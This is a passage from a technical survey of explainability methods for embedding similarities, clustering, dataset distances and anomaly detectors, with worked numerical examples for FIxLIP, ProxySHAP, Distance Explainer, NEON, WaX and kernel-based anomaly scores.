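The original estimator for the Shapley-Taylor index samples masks separately for each pair. Hamilton and colleagues replace this with a single regression. They draw random masks, record the similarity for each, and fit a function with one coefficient for every feature and every pair. A mask that leaves $m$ of the $n$ features visible gets the weight

$$\Lambda = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{m}\binom{m}{2}(n-m)}.$$

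Every sampled mask now helps estimate all the pairs. In tests on random networks with 15 inputs, using each mask for all the pairs often reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many evaluations. For photographs, Hamilton and colleagues used 20,000 evaluations per pair of images.

The weight is infinite if all the features are visible, which forces the scores to add up correctly. It is also infinite if no feature or only one is visible, so the fit has to be exact for images that are almost entirely hidden. An encoder was probably never trained on images like these.

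### FIxLIP

Hubert Baniecki and colleagues give the user control over how much to hide. Their method FIxLIP, from *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, explains the cosine similarity between an image and a caption. It approximates the similarity for a set $M$ of visible tokens (image patches and pieces of words) with a quadratic surrogate:

$$\hat{v}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}.$$

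The scores $e$ minimise the average squared error $(v(M) - \hat{v}(M))^2$ over random masks in which each token is independently visible with probability $p$. A pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word.

The resulting pair scores are known as weighted Banzhaf interactions, after an index of voting power. Each $e_{ij}$ is the average of

$$v(M\cup\{i,j\}) - v(M\cup\{i\}) - v(M\cup\{j\}) + v(M)$$

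over random masks of the other tokens. This is the formula for the dividend of a pair, except that other tokens may be visible too. At $p = 0.5$, all masks count equally, and the method is the same as an index that Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. A higher $p$ puts more weight on inputs that are nearly complete.

A small example shows what $p$ does. Suppose two patches each show half of a bee, and the similarity rises from 0 to 1 only if both patches and the word "bee" are visible. The surrogate has no term for three tokens, so it has to approximate this with single and pair scores:

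| $p$ | Score of each pair | Score of each token | Surrogate for the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.49 | 0.973 |

The true similarity of the full input is 1. A higher $p$ makes the surrogate more accurate on the full input but less accurate on masks that hide a lot. Shapley-Taylor scores would be one third for each pair and 0 for each token, which add up to exactly 1. FIxLIP gives up this exact completeness to get a better fit across the masks the user cares about. The same effect of $p$ appears in CLIP, where $p = 0.7$ gave more faithful results when up to half of the input was missing and $p = 0.3$ did better when more was missing.

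A user who wants an ordinary heatmap can convert the result to first-order scores with

$$R_i = e_i + p\sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}.$$

In the earlier example with two matching pairs, this gives all four features 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, and the matching disappears again.

The pair scores can reveal surprising matches. In one image, the strongest interaction was between the text token "doll" and a patch containing the written word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues say the model could be described as right for the wrong reasons.

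### Reusing embeddings

FIxLIP needs many similarity scores, but computing them with a dual encoder takes little compute because the two inputs are embedded separately. The software can embed 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, then compare every image with every caption. This gives a million scores from 1,000 runs of each encoder.

Each masked image appears in 1,000 of these scores, so the scores are not independent. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the surrogate's error is still unbiased, and that its variance is at worst of the same order as it would be with about 1,000 independent pairs. The shortcut made inference more than 20 times faster for SigLIP-2, a newer encoder of the same kind as CLIP. The whole procedure became only about five times faster, because sampling masks and fitting the regression also take time.

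The shortcut works because each token is hidden or left visible independently of the others, so the image mask and the caption mask can be drawn separately. It is unknown whether the weights for Shapley interactions can be separated this way, which is one reason for using Banzhaf interactions. With the shortcut, Baniecki and colleagues could use about two million similarity scores per explanation, compared with about 131,000 for Shapley interactions in a similar running time.

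The number of pairs is another obstacle, because 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs to estimate. FIxLIP can first compute single scores and keep only the 72 most important tokens, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or it can keep only the 5,880 pairs of a patch and a text token. Selecting tokens by their single scores could miss a token that matters mainly through its interactions, if their positive and negative effects cancel out.

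### Fewer model calls with ProxySHAP

Even with 72 tokens, the surrogate has 2,629 coefficients, so a plain regression on 1,000 similarity scores has more unknowns than data points. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the similarity from the mask, then computes interactions for the trees instead of the encoder.

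This second step is exact and fast because each leaf of a tree is a simple rule. Suppose a leaf predicts 0.8 if patch A and word A are visible and patch B is hidden. If all masks are equally likely, patch B is hidden half the time, so the leaf adds 0.4 to the interaction between patch A and word A. It adds −0.4 to the interaction between patch A and patch B, since showing patch B cancels the effect. Each pair's score is the sum of these contributions over all the leaves. Two tokens that never occur together on a path through a tree get a score of zero, so only a limited set of pairs can have nonzero scores.

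The trees only approximate the encoder, so ProxySHAP can use the same samples to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result. This correction is noisy, and for Shapley interactions the bound on its variance grows with the number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 features or for very large samples.

In tests on the FIxLIP game with 200 captioned photographs and two versions of CLIP, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than the original regression for the same computing time. The tests used between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls per explanation. Adding the correction did not improve the explanations and made the computation about ten times slower.

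In this comparison, each call ran both encoders on one masked image and one masked caption, so neither method reused embeddings. With reuse, 1,000 calls provide about 26,000 similarity scores for the CLIP version with smaller patches and about 279,000 for the version with larger patches. ProxySHAP still helped when there were few calls, especially for the version with smaller patches, which has more tokens to explain. The trees are therefore most useful when model calls take a lot of compute or when the encoder's embeddings can't be reused.

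### Ranking masks by distance

Some users need less detail than pair scores provide. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) return to first-order heatmaps to explain the distance between an input and a fixed reference item. Their method needs only the reference item's embedding, so the item can be an image, a caption or anything else the encoder accepts.

Distance Explainer adapts RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a masking method for image classifiers. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. For embeddings, the obvious replacement for the class score is the similarity score. RELAX uses it for single images, and *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) uses it for pairs of faces. Meijer and Bos first tried weighting masks by distance, but the distances typically differed by less than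 0.0001, so all the masks had practically the same weight. Exaggerating the differences required separate tuning for each image and often left only a few masks with any influence.

They solved this by using only the order of the distances:

1. Hide random parts of the image in 1,000 different ways, leaving about half of it visible each time.
2. Embed each masked image and compute its cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) to the reference item.
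3. Rank the masks by distance.
4. Add up the 100 masks with the smallest distances and subtract the 100 with the largest.

A pixel gets a positive score if it tends to be visible when the masked image is close to the reference item, and a negative score if it tends to be visible when the masked image is far from it. Using only the closest masked images or only the furthest gives almost the same pattern, so combining the two mainly reduces noise.

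In the toy encoder, the cosine similarity to $x'$ is 0.990 with only the first feature of $x$ visible, 0.800 with only the second, and 0.949 with both. Keeping only the masks with the highest and lowest similarity gives the features scores of 1 and −1. Gradient times input gave both features positive scores in this comparison, 0.443 and 0.506. Its score for the second feature is that feature's share of the dot product, whereas masking shows that removing the feature brings the input closer to $x'$.

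The ranking discards the size of the differences. Even if the masks barely affected the distance, the method would still select the top and bottom 100 and draw a map, so it is useful to also check the range of distances. Users can also repeat the calculation with new random masks to see how much the scores vary. For a photograph of a bee compared with one of a fly, the standard deviation of a pixel's score across runs averaged 0.139 with 100 masks and 0.031 with 2,000.

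In that comparison, the bee's wings increased the similarity between the two images and its stripes reduced it. For these image pairs, Meijer and Bos used the 1,000 class probabilities of an ImageNet classifier as the embedding, which made the results easier to interpret than those of a typical encoder. They also tested CLIP with captions as reference items, and those maps were slightly less sharp.

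As with FIxLIP, the amount of masking can change the explanation. Meijer and Bos used CLIP to compare a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". When 20% to 90% of the image was visible, the map highlighted the body of the car. When 10% or less was visible, it highlighted the wheels, perhaps because wheels on their own could belong to a bicycle. They recommend trying several settings.

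## Why was a data point assigned to this cluster?

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, represents each cluster by its centroid, the average of its members, and assigns a point to the cluster with the nearest centroid. This rule doesn't produce a number that an attribution method could divide among features, and it has no layers for LRP to work through. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) solves both problems with neuralization, which rewrites a trained clustering model as a neural network that makes the same assignments. The paper's method, NEON (neuralization-propagation), then uses LRP to pass the network's output back to the input features.

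### Turning k-means into a network

Let $\mu_c$ be the centroid of the cluster to explain and $\mu_k$ the centroid of a rival. The margin over that rival is how much farther away it is, in squared distance:

$$h_k = \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2 = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k)^{\top}x + \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 .$$

Both squared distances contain $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which cancels, so each margin is a linear function of the input. To get a score, suppose that the probability of a cluster is proportional to $e^{-\beta \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2}$, where the stiffness $\beta$ sets how sharply the probability falls with distance. The log-odds of membership are then

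$$f_c(x) = \log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{1-P(c\mid x)} = -\log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{-\beta h_k}.$$

Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is a soft minimum of the margins, because the smallest margin dominates the sum. A point has strong evidence for its cluster only if every other centroid is much farther away. The calculation is a two-layer network, with a linear layer that computes the margins and a pooling layer that takes their soft minimum. Its weights come directly from the centroids.

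With centroids A at $(0,0)$, B at $(4,0)$ and C at $(0,3)$, the point $x = (1, 0.5)$ has squared distances of 1.25, 9.25 and 7.25. It is therefore assigned to A, with a margin of 8 over B and 6 over C. With a stiffness of 1, the evidence for A is $-\log(e^{-8}+e^{-6}) \approx 5.87$.

LRP first divides this evidence among the rivals, giving more to those with smaller margins:

$$R_k = \frac{e^{-\beta h_k}}{\sum_{k'\neq c} e^{-\beta h_{k'}}}\, f_c .$$

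C receives 88% of the evidence, or 5.17, and B receives 0.70. Each rival's share then goes to the input features. The reference input is the midpoint $m_k$ between the two centroids, where the margin is zero:

$$R_i = \sum_{k\neq c} \frac{(x_i-m_{ik})\,w_{ik}}{h_k}\,R_k, \qquad w_k = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k).$$

A and B differ only in the first feature, and A and C only in the second. The first feature therefore gets 0.70 and the second 5.17.

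The numerator equals $(x_i-\mu_{ik})^2 - (x_i-\mu_{ic})^2$, which is feature $i$'s contribution to the margin. A feature with the same value in both centroids gets zero attribution, however large it is in the input.

Without the midpoints, the explanation can be badly wrong. Gradient times input gives the two features about −0.95 and −2.64, as if both counted against cluster A. The margins are $16 - 8x_1$ and $9 - 6x_2$, so all the positive evidence is in the constants, which gradient times input ignores. Kauffmann and colleagues originally used zero as the reference in the linear layer and noted that this could produce negative scores. They introduced the midpoints in a 2021 revision. With the midpoints, the explanation doesn't change when the point and all the centroids are shifted by the same amount.

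### Setting the stiffness

Changing the stiffness changes both the amount of evidence and its division among the features:

| Stiffness | Evidence for A | Share of rival C | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 62% | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 5.87 | 88% | 0.70 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 24.00 | 99.97% | 0.01 | 23.99 |

At high stiffness, the explanation covers only the nearest competing cluster, so it can change abruptly between two neighbouring points whose nearest competing clusters differ. At low stiffness, clusters that were never plausible alternatives also affect the scores.

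The log-odds do not quite match the k-means rule either. The point $(1.95, 1.45)$ is closest to A, but with a stiffness $\beta$ of 1 its probability of belonging to A is only 41%, so the log-odds for its assigned cluster are negative. The revision avoids this by explaining the smallest margin itself, which is positive exactly when k-means chooses the cluster. The point $(1, 0.5)$ then scores 6 at any stiffness, and $\beta$ affects only how LRP divides that score between the features. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ to one over the average score in the dataset. If 6 is a typical score, the features get 2.5 and 3.5, a much more even split than before. They found that a poor choice of $\beta$ usually made explanations only slightly less accurate, but users comparing two explanations should still check that both use the same $\beta$.

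### Curved clusters and deep embeddings

The boundaries between clusters in standard k-means are always flat. Kernel k-means allows curved boundaries by comparing a point with many members of each cluster. With the common Gaussian kernel, the distance to a cluster behaves like a soft minimum of the squared distances to its members.

The obvious network for this first computes all the squared distances, then takes the minimum for each cluster and subtracts. It gives the right output, but a distance has no direction. A neuron that holds the distance to one member cannot show which features favour one cluster over another. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore rearrange the calculation so that the subtraction comes first:

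$$\min_j d_j - \min_i d_i = \min_j \max_i\,(d_j - d_i),$$

where $i$ runs over members of the assigned cluster and $j$ over members of a rival. The same identity holds for soft minima and maxima. Each difference $d_j - d_i$ is linear in the input, just like a margin in k-means.

For example, suppose a cluster on a line has members at 0 and 2, a rival has one member at 5, and the point is at 1.5. The squared distances are 2.25, 0.25 and 12.25. The original network subtracts the cluster's smallest squared distance from the rival's, which gives $12.25 - 0.25 = 12$. The rearranged network subtracts each of the cluster's squared distances from the rival's, which gives 10 and 12, and takes the maximum, which is also 12. Only the rearranged network starts with linear neurons, which LRP can trace to features. A later section discusses whether networks with the same output should have the same explanation,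 which is a question about faithfulness.

The rearrangement makes the network much larger. With 20 clusters of ten members each, the obvious network computes 200 distances, while the rearranged one needs 1,900 differences to explain a single assignment. Kauffmann and colleagues advise representing each cluster by around ten points. Their method also drops some of the relevance that reaches barely active neurons, so the feature scores may not add up to the full evidence. The network matches kernel k-means exactly only if the clusters are equally spread out in the kernel's feature space.

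Clustering on embeddings is simpler to explain. The two k-means layers are added on top of the encoder, and LRP continues through the encoder to the original input. The same approach works for SCAN, a deep clustering method that computes each cluster's probability from the dot product of the embedding and a cluster vector. Some other deep clustering methods use a probability formula that cannot be rewritten as linear layers.

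Neuralization extends beyond clustering. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar structure of linear units and pooling layers in nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines. Distance-based anomaly detectors can be rewritten in much the same way.

### Is the network worth the trouble?

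The cluster evidence has a gradient, so general attribution tools can explain it directly. In the original study, Kauffmann and colleagues compared NEON with four such tools on handwritten digits, using the ten digit classes as clusters. They replaced pixels in order of importance with those of the closest input that had no evidence for the cluster, and rated an explanation as better if the evidence fell faster.

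NEON did better than squared gradients and gradient times input, but worse than integrated gradients and a method based on squared differences from a reference. The latter two had an advantage because they used the same reference as the test, and finding that reference for every digit took a lot of computation. The result shows that NEON is a good method that needs little computation, but not that neuralization is necessary for accurate explanations.

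The revised study has a broader test. It starts with an empty data point and adds features from most to least important, filling in the missing ones with plausible values from the dataset or with zeros. The score is the percentage of steps at which the model assigns the point to the right cluster. NEON came first for 14 of 16 clustering models. The table shows five of them:

| Data and model | Clusters | Random order | Squared features | One feature removed at a time | Integrated gradients | NEON |
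|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines, k-means | 6 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 77.0 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Newsgroups, kernel k-means | 20 | 40.1 | 42.8 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| Photographs, SCAN | 10 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
| Photographs, SCAN | 100 | 38.7 | 49.0 | 31.8 | 25.5 | 55.4 |
| Photographs, SCAN | 1,000 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 23.4 |

NEON's lead was small on most of the simple tabular datasets and much larger on several deep models. With 1,000 SCAN clusters, NEON did hardly better than a random ordering of the features, but it ranked first again with a higher value of $\gamma$, the LRP setting that favours positive contributions. For the photographs, the features were 256 feature maps inside the network rather than pixels.

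The baseline in the squared features column ranks features by their squared values and ignores the clusters, yet for seven of the 16 models it was either better than NEON or the best alternative to it. Features with extreme values tend to help identify a point's cluster whatever the model does, so a good score on this test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks.

For k-means, the study also tested a baseline that splits the margin over the nearest rival by feature, as in the numerator above. NEON reduces to this baseline in the limit of very high stiffness. NEON scored between 1.7 and 4 points higher than the baseline on the five k-means models, so its whole advantage there came from taking several rivals into account. With only two clusters there is just one rival, and the two methods did equally well.

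### What the cluster explanations revealed

In the digit experiment, the pixels that supported a 3 included two empty areas at its left edge, which would turn it into an 8 if filled in. Relevance passes through one neuron for each rival cluster, so the comparison with each rival can also be examined separately. For a 0, one part of the explanation was a vertical bar that set it apart from a 1.

Kauffmann and colleagues then clustered messages from 20 newsgroups. They represented each message by the average of its word vectors, which are individually uninterpretable. Averaging is linear, so they could combine it with the first layer of the network and get a score for each word. The clusters agreed poorly with the newsgroups, with an adjusted Rand index of 32%, where 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is the agreement expected by chance. But some of the disagreements looked reasonable. For example,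 two messages from different groups were both about software versions, and they were in the same cluster because of words like "version", "DOS" and "windows".

In another, less convincing pair, one message was about the orbit of Mercury and the other was an argument about morality that used atoms as an analogy. NEON highlighted "Einstein" in one and "atoms" in the other. Kauffmann and colleagues see a meaningful similarity, but the explanation could also mean that the model grouped the messages by vocabulary rather than subject. A few selected messages are not enough to establish whether the clustering as a whole is better than its score indicates.

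Clusters can also summarise what a network represents at a given layer. The team took the activations of the image classifier VGG-16 at every location in an image, grouped them into eight clusters and made a heatmap for each. On a drawing of a spiral, clusters from the third of the network's five blocks separated edges by angle and colour, while those from the fourth responded to curvature. On a painting of dogs playing poker, the third block had a cluster for fur, and the fifth had clusters for the dogs, the lamp and a painting on the wall.

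They checked this more systematically by comparing the heatmaps of four clusters with outlines that people had drawn around objects in photographs. NEON's heatmaps fitted the outlines better than the alternatives' heatmaps at every block except the last, where a variant of NetDissect, a method that learns from labelled concepts, did better. The match was closest in the lower layers, which suggests that colour and texture are better guides to an object's outline than the more abstract features in higher layers.

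### Replacing the clustering with a decision tree

Another approach is to describe the clusters with a few simple rules. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) uses a small decision tree in which every branch compares one feature with a threshold and every leaf is a cluster. For the three centroids above, the tree could assign a point to B if $x_1 > 2$, to C if $x_1 \le 2$ and $x_2 > 1.5$, and to A otherwise. The point $(1, 0.5)$ belongs to A because both its coordinates are below their thresholds.

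The rules are easy to follow, but they do not always match the clustering. The point $(2.5, 3)$ is closer to C than to B, but the tree puts it in B. If an organisation uses the tree to assign points, the explanation is exact, but the clusters may be worse. Dasgupta and colleagues measure how much worse by the k-means cost, the total squared distance of points from their centres. With $k$ clusters, their algorithm produces clusters whose cost is at most on the order of $k^2$ times the best possible. For k-medians, which uses absolute differences instead of squared ones, the factor is on the order of $k$. They also construct data for which every tree with $k$ leaves is worse than the best clustering by a factor that grows at least like $\log k$.

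Later work narrowed the gap. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) proves that for k-medians the factor is at most $1 + H_{k-1}$, where $H_{k-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}$. For ten clusters, this is about 3.8. These bounds are for the worst case, and results on real data are usually better. In *ExKMC* (2020), which allows more leaves than clusters, trees with $2k$ to $4k$ leaves came within 1–2% of the objective value of ordinary k-means on eleven datasets.

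*Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) describes a common strategy of treating the cluster labels as correct answers and training a standard decision tree to predict them, with accuracy as the natural measure of success. Dasgupta and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example with 500 points around $(-2,0)$, 500 around $(2,0)$, and a third cluster of two distant points at $(-2,v)$ and $(2,v)$. A standard algorithm first separates the two large groups, because this does most to sort the labels, and so splits the distant pair. If the tree has only three leaves, at least one of the distant points must then share a leaf with a large group. The tree misplaces very few points, but the total distance from points to their cluster centres grows without limit as $v$ increases. Dasgupta and colleagues' own algorithm chooses thresholds that separate as few points as possible from their centres,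 and it cuts off the distant pair first.

Standard trees are still useful because they can approximate clusters of any shape. *SpEx* (2025) gives the example of two interlocking crescents, which kernel k-means can separate but k-means cannot. A tree can then approximate the kernel k-means clusters.

A stand-in model can reproduce every cluster assignment and still give the wrong explanation. Suppose two features always rise and fall together. A k-means model with centroids at $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ uses both equally, but a tree can reproduce all its assignments from the first feature alone. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on cluster labels may hide a Clever Hans effect in the clustering or introduce one of its own. For algorithms they cannot rewrite exactly, such as DBSCAN, they suggest fitting the kernel k-means network to the clusters instead. The network is still an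 approximation, but like DBSCAN, it works by comparing distances.

Trees do little to explain clusters of embeddings. A rule such as "coordinate 517 is above 0.2" means nothing to a user, and rotating the embeddings would require a different tree even though the clusters stayed the same. NEON avoids these problems by continuing the attribution through the encoder to pixels or words.

Two recent methods address other questions about clusters. *Cluster LOCO* (2026) measures how much each feature contributes to the whole clustering rather than to one assignment. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) looks for changes that would move a point to another cluster, allowing for some features mattering more than others. A counterfactual and an attribution can differ considerably on how important each feature seems. In the example with three centroids, raising either feature by just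 over 1 takes the point $(1, 0.5)$ out of cluster A, so the two features look equally important by this standard, but their NEON scores at a stiffness of 1 were 0.70 and 5.17. This happens because B is farther from A than C is, so the same step towards the boundary changes the margin over B more than the margin over C.

### Explaining the distance between two datasets

Neuralization can also show why two datasets differ. The Wasserstein distance measures the least effort needed to move the points of one dataset onto those of the other. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) introduces WaX, a method that divides this distance among pairs of points and then among features.

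Finding the best way to match the points is a complicated optimisation, so WaX solves it once and then keeps the matching fixed. If $\gamma_{kl}$ is the fraction of the total mass that moves from $x_k$ to $y_l$, the distance becomes a network with two layers:

$$z_{kl} = \lVert x_k-y_l\rVert, \qquad \mathcal{W}_p = \Big(\sum_{k,l}\gamma_{kl}\,z_{kl}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Each pair receives a share of $\mathcal{W}_p$ proportional to $\gamma_{kl}\,z_{kl}^{\,p}$. With ordinary Euclidean distances, each feature then receives a part of this share proportional to its squared difference. The scores add up to the Wasserstein distance.

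Suppose one dataset contains $(0,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and the other contains $(3,0)$ and $(0,5)$. The best matching moves one point 3 units along the first feature and the other 1 unit along the second. For $p = 2$, the distance is $\sqrt{(9+1)/2} \approx 2.24$, of which the first feature contributes 2.01 and the second 0.22. For $p = 1$, the distance is 2, and the features contribute 1.5 and 0.5. A higher $p$ therefore gives more weight to the points that move furthest, in both the distance and its explanation.

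Naumann and colleagues tested WaX by keeping or removing the highest-scoring features and recomputing the distance. WaX matched or beat the three alternatives in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and distance. Removing one feature at a time was often nearly as accurate, but it requires solving the matching problem again for every feature.

Naumann and colleagues also tested whether WaX could recover known changes. They took measurements from the same place at two times of day, hid which readings belonged together, and compared the WaX scores with the true changes. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.85 to 0.95 for air quality readings but only 0.83 to 0.88 for electricity data, where giving every feature the same score did better, at 0.84 to 0.94. A version of WaX that matches every point equally with every other reached 0.88 to 0.98 on the electricity data. WaX explains the matching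 it is given, and the matching that moves points the least is not always the true one. Naumann and colleagues make the same point about noise and other weaknesses of the Wasserstein distance.

Scores for individual embedding coordinates would again be hard to interpret, so the team developed a version that searches for the directions in the embedding space that contribute most to the distance. They applied it to CLIP embeddings of 10,000 images from each of two collections of face photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. Since CLIP also embeds words, they could describe each direction by the closest of the 20,000 most frequent English words.

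A single direction accounted for 26% of the distance. Words such as "actresses" were at one end, and "congressman" and "grandfather" were at the other, which reflects the smaller share of young women in Labeled Faces in the Wild. A search for 100 directions, which together covered 84% of the distance, found that Labeled Faces in the Wild also had more glasses, tennis equipment and pictures with several people. Unlike the coordinates, these directions do not depend on the choice of axes. The words are only the closest matches from a fixed list of common words, and the team checked them against the image pairs that contributed most to each direction.

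## Why did an input receive a high anomaly score?

An anomaly score depends on whether any normal data are close to the input, while a cluster assignment depends on which centroid is closest. Labelled anomalies are usually too rare and too varied to train a classifier, so most detectors learn what normal data look like and give high scores to inputs that deviate. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors into four groups: those that estimate probabilities, those that draw a boundary around the normal data, those that try to reconstruct the input, and those that measure distances. Well-known detectors from the probability, boundary and distance groups compute versions of the same score, but reconstruction works differently and has its own problems.

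### One score behind three detectors

Let $u_1, \dots, u_N$ be the normal examples. The shared score is a soft minimum of the squared distances to them:

$$f(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{-\gamma\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}\Big).$$

The setting $\gamma$ has the same role as the stiffness in the previous section and is unrelated to the $\gamma$ of LRP. If $\gamma$ is very large, only the nearest example matters and $f$ is the score of a nearest-neighbour detector. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, $f$ approaches the average squared distance.

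A kernel density estimate places a bell-shaped bump on every normal example and averages the bumps' heights at $x$. This average equals the one inside the logarithm up to a constant factor, so the estimate's negative log-probability, divided by $\gamma$, is $f(x)$ plus a constant.

A one-class support vector machine keeps only some of the training examples, the support vectors $u_j$, and gives each a weight $\alpha_j$. Its output is $\sum_j \alpha_j e^{-\gamma\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}$, which is high for typical inputs. The negative logarithm of this output, divided by $\gamma$, is a soft minimum of the squared distances to the support vectors, with $-\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\log\alpha_j$ added to each, so support vectors with small weights count as further away.

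The logarithm does not change which of two inputs is more anomalous, but it does affect the explanation. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) points out that the original output levels off near zero far from the data, whereas a measure of anomaly should keep growing with distance. The paper also argues that normal and anomalous inputs need different kinds of explanation. An input is normal if it resembles any one of the examples, so the natural explanation lists the examples it resembles. Features do not help here, because an input that coincides with a normal example looks equally normal from every direction. An input is anomalous only if it is far from all the examples, so the useful information is the direction in which it differs from them.

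### Dividing the score among examples and features

The soft minimum is a two-layer neural network. The first layer computes the distances and the second pools them, so relevance propagation can pass the score back in two steps.

The first step divides the score among the normal examples. Write $d_j$ for the squared distance to example $j$. Adding the same amount to every $d_j$ raises the score by exactly that amount, so subtracting $f(x)$ from each of them brings the score to zero. Kauffmann and colleagues use these reduced distances as the reference point for a Taylor expansion. The derivative of the score with respect to $d_j$ is

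$$p_j = \frac{e^{-\gamma d_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-\gamma d_{j'}}},$$

which depends only on the differences between the distances and is therefore the same at the reference point. Each distance has changed by $f(x)$, so example $j$ receives

$$R_j = p_j\, f(x).$$

The nearest examples get the largest shares, and the shares add up to the score. Some of the reduced distances may be negative, which no real input could produce, but the method's reference point for the pooling layer doesn't have to correspond to a real input.

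The second step divides each share among the features. Along the straight line from $u_j$ to $x$, integrated gradients splits a squared distance into the squared differences of the individual features. The features therefore receive

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i-u_{ij})^2}{\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}\,R_j ,$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the value of feature $i$ in example $j$.

Take the input $(3,1)$ and the normal examples $(1,1)$ and $(3,4)$. The squared distances are 4 and 9. The input differs from the first example only in feature 1 and from the second only in feature 2, so each example's share goes entirely to one feature:

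| $\gamma$ | Anomaly score | Share of the nearer example | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.47 | 51% | 3.32 | 3.15 |
| 0.2 | 5.90 | 73% | 4.31 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 4.69 | 99% | 4.66 | 0.03 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the explanation is that the input differs from the nearest normal example by 2 units in feature 1. With a lower $\gamma$, the explanation also reflects the input's larger difference from the other example in feature 2.

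This version of the second step comes from the Clever Hans study by Kauffmann and colleagues. The 2018 paper used a more cautious rule. It treated each share as a multiple of the squared distance plus a constant, and left any positive constant unassigned, since that constant would remain even if the input moved to the normal example. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the features in the example would then get only 2.92 and 1.59, and 1.39 of the score would be assigned to neither. This has some merit, because the soft minimum is not zero for normal data. Even the normal example $(1,1)$ has a score of 3.11 at this setting. The newer rule satisfies completeness, but it attributes to the features some of the score that a normal input would also have.

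Using the gradient of the score instead would fail to explain some anomalies. Suppose the normal examples lie at 0 and 4 on a line. An input at 2 has a score of 4, the highest of any point between them, but its gradient is zero because moving in either direction brings it closer to one of the examples. The two-step rule attributes the full score of 4 to the feature.

To test the rule, Kauffmann and colleagues trained one-class support vector machines on small patches of CIFAR-10 photographs and removed pixels in order of the rule's scores. They removed each pixel by deleting its differences from all the support vectors at once, because overwriting a pixel can make an image look even stranger. The anomaly score fell faster than when they ranked pixels by squared gradients, differences from the nearest support vector or an edge detector. The test suits the method, since deleting a pixel removes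 exactly the squared differences used in the second step.

They also applied the rule to online comments, with one feature for each word that is either present or absent. The detector was trained on neutral messages. In one sarcastic personal attack, "fantastic" received the highest score because the word is rare in neutral messages, not because the model detects sarcasm. Words missing from the comment, such as "the" and "to", also received scores because most neutral messages contain them. Gradient times input would miss these absent words because it gives zero to every feature whose value is zero.

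Squared differences depend on the units of measurement. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared differences by a million, which can make length dominate both the score and the explanation. Ruff and colleagues warn that features with wide ranges can hide anomalies in other features.

Distances between pixels also have little to do with meaning. In an example by Ruff and colleagues, a white cat is closer in pixel space to a dog than to the other cats. Detectors can measure distances between embeddings instead. PatchCore, for instance, embeds each patch of an image with a pretrained network and finds the distance to the closest stored patch from a normal image. The largest of these distances is the anomaly score. The attribution then has to continue through the encoder to the pixels, as it does for clusters of embeddings.

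### The same score in frequencies

A heatmap shows where an image is anomalous but not whether the cause is a large stain or fine-grained noise. Kauffmann and colleagues address this with a virtual layer, which converts the image into another set of features and back. The detector's output stays the same, but the attribution can stop between the two conversions and score the new features.

They use the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from broad gradients to fine checkerboards. These patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so converting to frequencies is a kind of rotation and preserves distances:

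$$\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k^{\top}(x-u_j)\big)^2 .$$

The second step can therefore divide an example's share by frequency, just as it did by pixel. A two-pixel image has only two patterns: the low frequency $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, where both pixels change together, and the high frequency $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, where they change in opposite directions. If an input differs from a normal example by $(2,2)$, the squared distance is 8, all of it from the low frequency. If it differs by $(2,-2)$, the squared distance is still 8, but all of it comes from the high frequency. Each pixel contributes 4 in both cases, so the pixel heatmaps would be identical.

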